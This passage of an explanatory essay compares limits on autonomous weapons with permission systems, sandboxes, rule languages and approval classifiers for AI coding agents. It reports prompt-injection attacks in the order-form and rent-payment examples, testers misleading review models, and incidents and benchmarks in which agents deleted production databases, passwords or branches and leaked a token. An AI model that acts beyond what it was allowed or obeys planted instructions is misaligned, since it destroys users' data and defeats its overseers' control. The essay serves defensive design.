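| Who or what judges them? | Sensors and software for what they can measure; people for the rest, either at the time or beforehand through thresholds and tables |
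| What enforces it? | A component that can block an attack, such as Arkin's governor; a language model that checks its own plans gives weaker protection |
| What is the fallback? | Hold fire, keep watching and ask a person; for a ship under missile attack, holding fire may be the greater danger |
| When does the permission expire? | When the mission ends or the commander changes the rules; a machine without a link keeps the old rules unless they carry an expiry time |

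## Permission systems for software agents

A software agent's actions are easier to inspect than those of a robot at a checkpoint, which has to interpret its surroundings from sensor data. Each of the agent's actions starts as a written command that another program, the permission system, can read before the command runs. The permission system then allows the command, blocks it or refers it to a person.

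If the permission system wrongly allows a command, the company may lose data, and if it wrongly refuses one, the ordering service stays down. Asking an engineer to decide is also risky, because an engineer who gets too many questions may stop reading them.

The usual guide to choosing among these answers is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as giving each component exactly the rights its job needs. This is fairly simple for a program that does the same job every day, but the repair agent's job changes as it learns more. Before it reads the logs, nobody knows whether the repair will involve deleting files, changing a setting or only restarting a program. Somebody must either grant all those rights in advance, which is more than the job will need, or adjust them during the repair.

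### One tool call from proposal to result

Suppose the agent has found that the disk is full and that old order files take up most of the space. The language model inside the agent can only produce text, so it writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details:

`delete_file(path="/exports/orders-november.csv")`

The program that runs the agent, known as the harness, passes this text to the permission system before anything happens to the file. The permission system then checks the call against its rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a matching refusal rule blocks the call in every mode, according to Anthropic's documentation. If no rule matches, the default applies, which may be to refuse, to ask the engineer or to consult a second AI model.

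If the call is allowed, the harness deletes the file and reports how much space is now free. If it is refused, the harness returns the reason, and the model can propose something else, such as moving the file to another disk.

The engineer may also have written "never delete order files" in the agent's instructions. Anthropic points out that instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. An instruction given in a message can also be lost when Claude Code condenses the earlier conversation during a long session. Anthropic's *Permission modes* recommends a refusal rule for a hard guarantee.

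### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts what a running command can access, which limits the damage if the permission system wrongly allowed it. The operating system enforces these restrictions, so they also apply to any programs the command starts.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines a sandbox with an approval policy. By default, it has no network access and can typically touch only the current project folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. *Running Codex safely* describes the network policy OpenAI uses for its own staff, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

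In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how such restrictions affect coding agents. They ran 12 agents on 89 tasks, three times each, with full access and then under tighter limits. The strictest setting allowed only listed network destinations, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Under this setting, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible, but they can account for at most 7.9 points of any agent's drop in success rate.

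The agents were not told what the limits were and discovered them only when commands failed. Most of the extra failures were runs that ran out of time or ended with a wrong solution. A wrong solution could be especially harmful at the company, because the agent might report a successful repair while the service was still down. Telling agents about their limits might prevent some of these failures, though the experiment didn't test that.

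A sandbox also can't protect the things an agent needs to change. The repair agent must be able to delete files from the full disk, which also holds last month's orders. Allowing it to delete other files but not the orders requires rules about individual actions.

### Rules checked before each action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for such rules. A rule has a trigger, one or more conditions to check, and a response. One for the repair agent could look like this:

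```
rule @protect_only_copies
trigger delete_file
check !has_backup
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule makes the agent ask the user before it deletes a file that has no backup. The rule could instead stop the task, substitute a different action, or have the model re-examine its plan. Most of the difficulty is in writing the `has_backup` function, which an engineer has to do. If the function only looks for a file of the same name in another folder, it will count an empty file as a backup.

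To test the language, Wang and colleagues wrote rules based on descriptions of the risks, then gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts. Excluding two categories in which the code did not contain the expected flaw, the rules flagged 91% of attempts. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run after judging them harmless.

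In a test with household robots, the rules prevented every hazardous action, but success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. Both tests show how well rules work when their writers know which dangers to expect. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write rules after seeing a tenth of the coding cases. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the rest.

AgentSpec allows any action that triggers none of its rules, so the rules have to list the dangers. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks any tool call that no rule allows, so its rules have to list what the task requires. This is closer to least privilege, but the list is hard to write in advance for a job like the repair.

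Progent has a language model write the first list from the user's request. For the repair, this list might let the agent read logs and restart the ordering service. As the agent learns more, the language model can propose changes. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new list would allow any call that the old one did not. If A(P) is the set of calls that list P allows, the change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if

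A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval. After the agent found the disk full, somebody would have to approve letting it delete old files, because that would expand its permissions.

The same check can catch an expansion caused by an attacker. For example, a customer could type instructions into the name field of an order form. The instructions would appear in the logs with the order, and the agent might follow them as if they came from the engineer. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

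Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as banking and email in which some of the data contains planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so these results depended on the language model writing sensible lists, not on anyone rejecting bad changes. When a person reviewed the first list and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have few to review.

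*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised an earlier version of Progent because its guarantees depended on people writing correct and complete rules by hand, and because planted text could cause an update to loosen those rules. The solver addresses the second problem only if the approver sometimes refuses.

### Separating the plan from the data

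CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, aims to keep untrusted data from changing the agent's plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes a successor, explains how CaMeL works. One language model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another extracts information from untrusted material, such as emails or logs, but cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or refuses the call.

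If the plan is to find the failed program's name in the logs and restart it, a planted instruction to email the customer list can't add a step. A different one could still make the second model return the wrong program name. But the name is labeled as coming from the logs, so a policy could refuse the restart unless the name is on a list of the company's own services.

CaMeL stops nearly all the AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). But Davidovich and colleagues report that it lowers task success by several points and uses 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that plans written in Python, even a restricted form, are hard to analyse before they run. CaMeLoT makes this analysis possible by using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the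 order of events.

The design seems best suited to tasks that the user can describe fully, such as paying a known bill. It suits fault-finding less well, because the engineer asks only for the service to be restored and the next step depends on what the logs contain. Even a plan with a branch for each likely cause would, like a fixed written procedure, fail to cover causes that its author didn't expect.

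### Agents that overstep without an attacker

Progent and CaMeL are mainly defences against attackers, but agents also go beyond what their users want when nobody is attacking them. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task. In 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS and a backup on the same storage volume. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites both cases. A rule against deleting anything without a backup might not have saved PocketOS's data, because a backup existed until the agent destroyed it. A better rule would require a backup that the agent cannot reach.

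Anthropic has recorded similar behaviour in agents used by its own staff. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes these incidents to models taking initiative that the user did not intend. It adds that the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model, documents the same pattern.

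Qu and colleagues measured how often this happens by running four coding agents about 7,500 times on 500 harmless requests. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and the only copy of the passwords for a live system, and three of the four agents deleted the passwords.

Three of the agents usually act without asking, and they overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent and the model. The fourth, OpenHands, asks before it continues, and it overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the software around the model.

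Claude Code never overstepped in a set of scenarios where the request stated what the user had authorised, but it overstepped in 17.1% of them after the researchers removed that statement. Stating the scope is therefore an easy precaution. A benchmark whose requests all list the boundaries can make an agent look safer than it is, because ordinary users rarely list them.

A second benchmark gave a less reassuring result for agents that ask. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 20 combinations of agent and model 500 times each, and the agents overstepped in 19.5% of runs. The software around the model, or harness, accounted for 56% of the variation between combinations, and the model for 21%. But the worst combination, which overstepped in 57% of its runs, used OpenHands. The benchmark concentrated on the scenarios that caused the most trouble and added pressure to overstep, so 19.5%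 is not an estimate for everyday use. The result does suggest that agents that usually ask can fail to do so under pressure, which is a reason to have the harness enforce asking.

### Permission modes and approval fatigue

Coding agents let their users choose how often the harness asks. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code.

| Mode | What runs without asking |
|---|---|
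| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files and common file commands |
| Plan | Reading and exploratory commands, but no edits until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Everything that a second model does not block |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance; the harness refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything; Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines |

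Interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode. According to OpenAI, Codex users separately set the sandbox limits, decide whether the agent may ask to go beyond them, and choose whether a person or a reviewing agent answers its requests.

These automatic modes are partly a response to approval fatigue, which sets in when people approve so many requests that they stop checking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are probably harmless, but the difference between the two figures suggests that users pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command.

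A controlled study by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, during each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. None of the testers' own work was at risk, so an engineer protecting a live database would probably be more careful. Even so, the decline suggests that systems should not rely on frequent permission requests.

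Many users also avoid the questions by setting standing rules. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that allowed either every shell command or every command starting with the name of a language such as Python. The second kind of rule permits almost as much as the first, since a Python program can delete files or send data.

### Approval by a second model

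In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, judges actions in the user's place. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then allows most reading and most edits inside the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as changing live systems, mass-deleting data in cloud storage and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. The repair agent therefore could not delete last month's orders unless the engineer had specifically approved the deletion.

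The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. As a result, it may be unable to distinguish a job number returned by a search from one the agent made up.

In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. If an agent tried one such action in each of five sessions, a 17% miss rate would mean about a 61% chance that at least one got through.

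In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

Later results were better. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. That comparison is weaker evidence because people may choose manual approval for different kinds of work.

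OpenAI's version sends fewer actions to the reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The coding agent found another way forward in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

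The reviewing agent refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. However, it does not review actions inside the sandbox, so it would miss a careless deletion in the project folder. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled it into approving commands, and do not expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

Most of these figures come from companies reporting on their own products. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and the overnight repair is such a change. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is available, the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working.

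### Why a list of allowed tools is not a purpose

The classifier's mistakes about consent point to a wider problem. A permission covers an action, but the user cares about the action's purpose, and the same tool can serve the user or an attacker.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an AgentDojo task in which a user asks an agent to update a rent payment after reading the landlord's notice. An instruction planted in the notice tells the agent to redirect a different regular payment to the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a list of allowed tools must permit both or neither. A rule that checks the payment number and recipient can allow the user's change and block the attacker's, as can the Google policies that depend on what the agent has already read.

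Sharma and colleagues built Ajar, a test that measures how much unnecessary power a defence leaves open. It proposes calls that a task doesn't need and records which ones the defence would allow, even if no agent ever tries them. Each call has a weight, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible payment, and the score is the share of the total weight that the defence allows. If the test proposed ten unnecessary reads and one unauthorised payment, a defence that blocked every read but allowed the payment would score 27/37, or 73%.

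Ajar was applied to five defences, including Progent, CaMeL and Claude Code's auto mode, on 97 tasks. Two of the defences left almost the same amount open, but agents completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks under the slightly stricter one. A stricter limit therefore does not have to make an agent less useful.

Checking a command's exact wording is not always enough either. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which runs whatever cleaning steps a project's build file contains. It deletes temporary files in one project, and the source code and its history in another.

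The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox before deciding whether to allow it. A reviewing model then receives a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted, and compares these effects with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the sandbox to its earlier state.

On a benchmark of 682 tasks, Caper allowed harm in 6.7%, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems. The team also built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool hid a harmful action. Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of these, while the other systems allowed it in 35.3% to 94.1%. Caper wrongly blocked only one of 102 harmless versions of the same tasks.

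Caper can undo only what happens inside its sandbox, so it blocks outgoing connections during the trial run. Some of the repair agent's actions have effects that can't be undone after a trial, such as a restart that cancels customers' orders in progress. Knowing an action's effects also doesn't show whether the user wanted them. Deleting November's orders could be routine if the company had already archived them but disastrous otherwise, so somebody has to tell the agent or its reviewer whether it had.

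### Six answers for permission systems

| Question | Permission system for a software agent |
|---|---|
| What does it restrict? | Tool calls, such as commands, file changes and network connections, but usually not the text the agent writes to its user |
| Which variables does it need? | The tool and its details, the user's request and the session so far; for some commands, their actual effects |
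| Who or what judges them? | Ordinary code for exact rules; a second AI model or a person for consent and purpose |
| What enforces it? | The harness, with the operating system enforcing the sandbox |
| What is the fallback? | Refuse and give a reason, so that the agent can try something else; after repeated refusals, ask a person or leave the action undone |
| When does the permission expire? | After one action or at the end of the task if it is specific; standing rules last until someone removes them |

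## Which changes of plan need a person

The four kinds of limit give different answers to the six questions.

| Question | Engagement zone | Geofence | Coded rules of engagement | Permission system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it restrict? | Using force | Where a vehicle may go | Force and, in some sets, pursuit or entry | A software agent's tool calls |
| Which variables does it need? | Point of impact, time, target type, number of attacks | Position, speed, stored boundary | Place, time and weapon; for harder rules, identity, intent and expected harm | The tool call, the user's request and the session so far |
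| Who or what judges them? | A receiver, a clock, a counter and image-recognition software | A satellite receiver, ideally with a second source | Sensors for what they can measure, people for the rest | Code for exact rules, a second model or a person for consent |
| What enforces it? | A block on weapon release | The autopilot or an independent monitor | A component that can block an attack | The harness and the operating system |
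| What is the fallback? | Hold fire, then ask, leave or self-destruct | Stop, turn away or land | Hold fire, watch and ask | Refuse, then ask or leave the action undone |
| When does the permission expire? | When the window closes, the cap is reached or the survey is too old | Often never | When the mission ends or the rules change | After one action or task; standing rules may never expire |

All four check one action or position at a time, and none limits how far a plan may change. Suppose staff expect the launchers to be in the east of the search area, but after ten minutes the aircraft's software decides that the west looks more promising and keeps the aircraft there for the other 30 minutes. The aircraft stays inside its geofence and attacks nothing, so it breaks no limit, but it has abandoned the search that the commander approved. Similarly, the software agent might set up a new server,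 copy the customer database to it and redirect the website there. A permission system could reasonably allow each command, even though together they would replace the failed system with a different one while the engineer slept.

A limit on replanning has to compare plans. If P₀ is the plan that a person approved and P is the plan that the system now prefers, the system may switch without asking only if

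P ∈ R(P₀, s, t, h)

Here R is the set of plans that the system may adopt alone, given the situation s, the time t and the history h. The limits on actions still apply, so a new plan cannot make a forbidden attack or deletion acceptable.

A filter on actions does not identify which changes of plan need a person. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy* (Husain and Porter, 2017) proposed an uncrewed combat aircraft that could change course, take over the role of a lost aircraft and add targets to its own list. A filter would keep its final choice of action within hard limits, but the aircraft could still replace its whole mission through a series of actions that each passed the filter.

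The *Rolling text* (2025) is a draft from the GGE on LAWS, the group of government experts that holds the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Under this draft, states should limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements, much as an engagement zone does. Separately, they should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention. The draft does not define "significantly", and the *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the talks from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records some concern about the word.

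According to United Nations transcripts, the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the text to allow a weapon to act alone within mission parameters that a person has authorised, including for navigation and self-protection. Navigation is usually harmless, but self-protection could mean dodging a missile or firing at the people who launched it, so a usable rule has to distinguish between kinds of change.

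### Seven kinds of change

| What changes | Aircraft | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Flies round a storm | Reaches the server through a backup connection |
| Timing | Waits for fog to clear | Delays a restart until fewer customers are ordering |
| Sensor or tool | Switches from camera to radar | Queries the database instead of reading logs |
| Weapon or method | Uses a larger bomb | Deletes old files instead of moving them |
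| Target inside the approved class | Turns from one launcher to another | Restarts a different program in the ordering service |
| Target outside the approved class | Attacks a fuel lorry | Restarts the payroll service |
| Goal | Defends nearby troops instead of hunting launchers | Starts to speed up the website after repairing it |

The later rows are generally more serious, but not always. A detour across a national border could do far more damage than a switch to a slightly larger bomb.

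Whether a second launcher falls inside the approved class depends on what the person approved. Under the Department of Defense directive, choosing a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, does not count as selecting a specific group of targets. A person must therefore select the second launcher before a semi-autonomous aircraft sent after the first can attack it, while an autonomous aircraft may already have approval to attack all launchers in the zone. In the United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva talks recorded a similar distinction between a specific group that the people planning the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, and a class from which the weapon picks its own targets.

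Husain and Porter also tabulated which sensor readings could lead to which changes. An engine fault could make their aircraft change course, lower a target's priority or end the mission. Only cameras, radar and similar sensors could make it add a target or fire a weapon. The most dangerous changes therefore depend entirely on software that interprets a scene, the part most likely to be wrong.

The aircraft could remove targets from its list as well as add them. A system can reasonably have more freedom to remove targets than to add them, because a wrong removal usually means a missed opportunity, while a wrong addition may kill someone. The exception is a target that will do harm if the aircraft leaves it alone, such as a launcher about to fire.

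### Four tests for asking a person

Asking about every change causes approval fatigue, and each answer takes time. A question is worth asking if

p × q × H > D

where p is the chance that the change is a mistake, q the chance that the person would notice, H the harm that the mistake would do and D the cost of waiting for an answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent wants to delete some old archives. There is a 2% chance that this is a mistake, the engineer would notice half of such mistakes, and a mistake would cost £100,000. The question is worth £1,000, so the agent should ask if the delay costs £400 in lost orders. If constant questions had worn the engineer down to noticing one mistake in ten, the same question would be worth only £200, less than the delay.

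Nobody will know these numbers accurately when the decision has to be made, and nobody can assign a value to a civilian's life to set H for an attack. Designers need tests that software can apply without such estimates. Four candidates are whether the change is irreversible, whether it reopens a legal or moral assessment, whether it relies on outdated facts, and whether it affects other people's plans.

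**Irreversible changes**, such as releasing a bomb or deleting the only copy of a file, need a person to approve them. Taken literally, this rule would cover almost every change, since an aircraft cannot recover the fuel it burns on a detour. It needs a threshold, such as any permanent loss larger than the approved plan allowed for. Waiting can be irreversible too, because a launcher may escape or fire while the aircraft holds back.

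Many changes become irreversible only at a particular moment. If the agent moves files to a folder that the server empties after 30 days, the engineer has 30 days to object. The system can often prepare alone and ask a person just before that moment, which also shortens the wait.

The GGE on LAWS draft calls for a person to assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. A commander who approves a mission has made that assessment for certain conditions. Switching to a larger bomb, or to a smaller one dropped closer to houses, changes the expected harm to civilians, so a person needs to make the assessment again.

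Recognising when an assessment no longer holds can be almost as hard as making it. Staff can reduce the problem by listing, at the time of approval, the measurable facts their assessment relied on, such as a bomb of no more than 250 kg and no school within 500 m. The aircraft then refers the decision to a person whenever one of these facts no longer holds. It will still miss anything nobody thought to list, as Arkin's governor would have missed a funeral in an open field. For the software agent, the assessment may concern privacy. Sending customer records to an outside diagnostic service deletes no data, but the company would need to decide whether the transfer was lawful.

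**Stale facts.** The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) illustrates the reason with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus may be back in purely civilian use by the time of the strike, whereas a tank is much less likely to lose its military status.

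Missile launchers are military by nature, but their surroundings change. Suppose the aircraft must not attack with anyone within 200 m of the target, and its last sweep found nobody within 500 m. A person walking at 1.5 m/s would need 200 seconds to cross the 300 m between, but a car at 15 m/s would need only 20. The missile takes 30 seconds to arrive, so a car could be inside the 200 m limit at impact even if the aircraft fired immediately after the sweep. A car covers 450 m in those 30 seconds, so the aircraft would have to sweep at least 650 m in every direction.

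When its information is out of date, the aircraft can often look again, and its camera may give a more recent view of the scene than anything a commander has. It needs to ask a person only if it cannot get a new reading, or if the new reading no longer fits the approval.

Some changes of plan affect other people's plans. A detour might take an aircraft through the path of friendly artillery shells, and restarting a shared database might interrupt a payroll run. These changes don't always need a person. The aircraft could reserve airspace through a scheduling program, which would involve a person only if two requests conflicted. This works only if the system can identify whose plans it might disrupt. A software agent restarting the database can't warn the payroll team if the company has no record that payroll uses it.

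A change of goal should always need a person, even if it passes all four tests. An agent that repaired the ordering service and then began to speed up the website might do nothing irreversible, raise no legal question, use fresh data and disturb nobody. It would still be doing work nobody requested, with access it received for the repair.

### A decision table

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, proposes a published matrix of rules on AI in targeting. The matrix would have 45 cells, one for each combination of five targeting phases, three tempos and three AI roles, but the article leaves them all blank. Sorting changes of plan by what changes gives a much shorter table, which a commander or a company could make stricter.

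| What changes | The system may decide alone if | It must ask if |
|---|---|---|
| Route | It stays inside the geofence and can still get home | The route conflicts with someone else's plan |
| Timing | The window is open and the facts are fresh | The window has closed, or it cannot refresh a stale fact |
| Sensor or tool | The new one is at least as reliable and gives no wider access | The new one is less reliable or can change more |
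| Weapon or method | It is on the approved list and the expected harm is no greater | It could cause a permanent loss that nobody approved |
| Target inside the approved class | Every fact listed at approval still holds | Any listed fact has failed |
| Target outside the approved class | Never, though it may watch and report | Always |
| Goal | Never, except to switch to its fallback | Always |

If a change belongs in several rows, the strictest answer applies.

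Suppose in minute 18 the aircraft finds a launcher parked 60 m from a school. The limits on area, time, type and number would allow an attack, because the launcher is in the zone and on the list of target types, the window is open, and the aircraft has made no attacks. The camera shows nobody within 200 m, but it cannot see through the school's roof. Under the decision table, the aircraft must ask a person before attacking, because the commander's assessment assumed that no school was within 500 m. It may circle, change sensors and keep tracking the launcher in the meantime.

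The question needs to contain enough information for a quick and informed answer. In a scenario from The Cove, a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that software has recommended, and the legal officer has 30 of those seconds. The article suggests the operator should state the recommendation, the software's confidence, the model that produced it and the origin of the data. For the launcher, the aircraft should add a picture, the distance to the school, the age of each fact and what it will do if nobody replies.

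The commander might refuse, approve a smaller weapon or tell the aircraft to wait. If the launcher then drives 3 km into open country and parks, the original approval covers it again, provided the listed facts hold there. If it instead seems to be preparing to fire from beside the school, destroying it becomes more valuable, but the danger to anyone in the building remains. The commander still has to weigh that value against the danger, unless the orders settled this beforehand.

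At the company, the agent frees space on the full disk, but orders still fail, and the logs point to a second faulty server that handles payments. The agent can read that server's logs without asking if its access already covers them, since reading changes nothing. But restarting the server could cut off payments in progress, and the payments team may be in the middle of its own work. The agent should wake the engineer instead of restarting it, even if the agent's login works on both servers.

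The agent could restart the second server without asking a person if it were one of several identical web servers and the engineer had approved one restart for each. Approving a class of servers is more useful than approving one machine, because nobody knows at the start which machine is faulty. The class still has to be narrow enough to exclude servers that handle payments.

### Small changes that add up

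Suppose the aircraft may shift its search area by up to 2 km without asking. One 2 km shift along a side of the 20 km square replaces 10% of the approved ground. Five such shifts in the same direction, each within the limit, move the area 10 km, and half of it is then ground that nobody assessed.

The fault lies in what the rule measures. If z₀ is the centre of the approved area and zₖ its centre after k shifts, the rule requires only that

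|zₖ − zₖ₋₁| ≤ 2 km

and this allows a total movement of 2k km. Measuring from the approved plan prevents the drift:

|zₖ − z₀| ≤ 2 km for every k

The aircraft may now shift its search area any number of times but can never search ground more than 2 km outside the original square. Staff can assess all the ground it might reach, about 573 square kilometres, which is 43% more than the square itself. If the 2 km limit were instead measured from the previous area at each shift, five shifts would raise that total to about 1,514 square kilometres.

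Some limits can't be exceeded gradually through a series of small changes. For example, the permission system Progent automatically accepts only changes that add no permissions, so even a hundred of them in a row add none. But small changes to distances, delays and amounts of money add up, so a system that limits these has to keep the approved plan in memory and compare every new plan with it.

Drift can also happen with a person's approval. An engineer who agrees to five small extensions of a repair may never notice how far the fifth is from the original request. Each time the system asks for approval, it should therefore show the total change as well as the latest one. The Department of Defense applies the same principle to weapons. A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from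 those in the approved version. "Substantially" is as vague as "significantly" in the Geneva draft, but the baseline is the approved version, so a series of small upgrades can add up to a change that needs review.

Separate allowances for each kind of change can permit a dangerous combination. The aircraft might shift its area 2 km towards a town and begin 20 minutes late, when children are walking to school. Either change could be harmless alone. The software can detect the problem only if it checks the whole new plan against the facts listed at approval, and those facts include "no pedestrians on the roads".

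### PACT and Playbook

More than 20 years ago, researchers on a British Ministry of Defence project designed a fighter cockpit that could take over tasks from an overloaded or disoriented pilot. In *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, Taylor, Brown and Dickson describe its six levels for dividing authority between pilot and software, called PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks). The last column of this table, which is not part of PACT, shows what each level would mean for an uncrewed aircraft that had lost contact with its operator.

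| Level | What the computer does | What the pilot does | Uncrewed aircraft with no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, commanded | Nothing | Everything | Does not act |
| 1, at call | Advises on request | Decides and acts | Does not act |
| 2, advisory | Advises | Decides and acts | Does not act |
| 3, in support | Advises, and acts if authorised | Authorises the action | Does not act |
| 4, direct support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Can revoke | Acts, because nobody can revoke |
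| 5, automatic | Acts | Can interrupt | Acts |

Before a flight, the pilot would agree a "contract" for each task, with a normal level and the conditions for changing it. In one example, the release of chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar, starts at level 5 and can drop to level 4, 2 or 0 in circumstances such as when less than 30% of the chaff is left.

Mission replanning had its own level, which the proposed rules would raise from 2 to 4 if the pilot was too disoriented to recover. Taylor and colleagues report a successful demonstration of software that helped pilots re-route around threats, but the rules for disorientation were still a proposal.

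When an aircraft is diving towards the ground, it makes sense to give the computer more authority as the pilot becomes less able to act. An aircraft that loses its link should likewise be free to avoid a mountain or fly home. But it should not gain more authority to attack, because a mistaken attack is more likely when no person can refuse it. A single level of authority for all replanning is therefore too coarse. Designers could give each of the seven kinds of change its own level, perhaps 5 for route and 3 for any target near a school.

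Playbook, an American approach from the same period, starts from the plan. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) compares the operator to a team captain who calls a play and leaves the players to carry it out. At the time, each drone over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers, and the research programme's goal was for one person to control at least five aircraft. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) argues that such delegation can improve performance while keeping the operator's workload manageable.

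The operator and the software share a tree of tasks. A ground attack must include flying in, attacking and flying out, and it may include suppressing air defences by one of three methods. A person must name the target, but the software may choose the route. One program checks that the plan is feasible and fills in the details, and another adjusts it during the flight. The tree is a natural place for designers to record which parts may change without a person, but they still have to decide how large an in-flight adjustment can be.

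In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller lists five ways to delegate: setting a goal, giving a full or partial plan, naming things to avoid, naming things to achieve, and setting priorities. Software given a goal must reach it by any available means, while software given a plan must follow it whatever the outcome, and either must report if it cannot. In one prototype, an operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, although neither of the two systems Miller describes was complete.

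An instruction to restore the ordering service by "any available means" could allow the software to delete last month's orders. The engineer can keep the goal and add things to avoid. Relying only on priorities would be riskier because, unlike the first four methods, setting priorities doesn't require the software to report failure. Software that ranks its options will nearly always find one that ranks highest, so it may never report that none of them is acceptable.

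### Expiry times, silence and lost links

A permission should last no longer than the facts behind it. If E is the end of the approved window, oᵢ the time when the system last observed fact i, and aᵢ how long it can trust that observation, the permission expires at

T = min(E, o₁ + a₁, o₂ + a₂, …)

Suppose the window closes after 40 minutes. At 22 minutes, the aircraft confirms that a launcher is parked, and this observation is valid for 60 seconds. Ten seconds later, the aircraft completes a sweep for people, which is also valid for 60 seconds. The permission expires at 23 minutes, when the first observation lapses. Because the missile needs 30 seconds to arrive, the aircraft must fire by 22 minutes and 30 seconds or look again.

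The same applies to answers. If the commander's approval arrives at 22 minutes and 45 seconds, the aircraft has to repeat both checks before acting. An engineer who wakes at seven and approves a deletion proposed at three may not know that a colleague began using the files at six, so the agent should check again before it deletes anything.

A system also has to distinguish a refusal from silence. After a refusal, it should not repeat the question unless the facts have changed, or it may wear the person down. If the link works but nobody replies, the system can ask someone else. If the link has failed, waiting longer helps only when it is likely to return in time.

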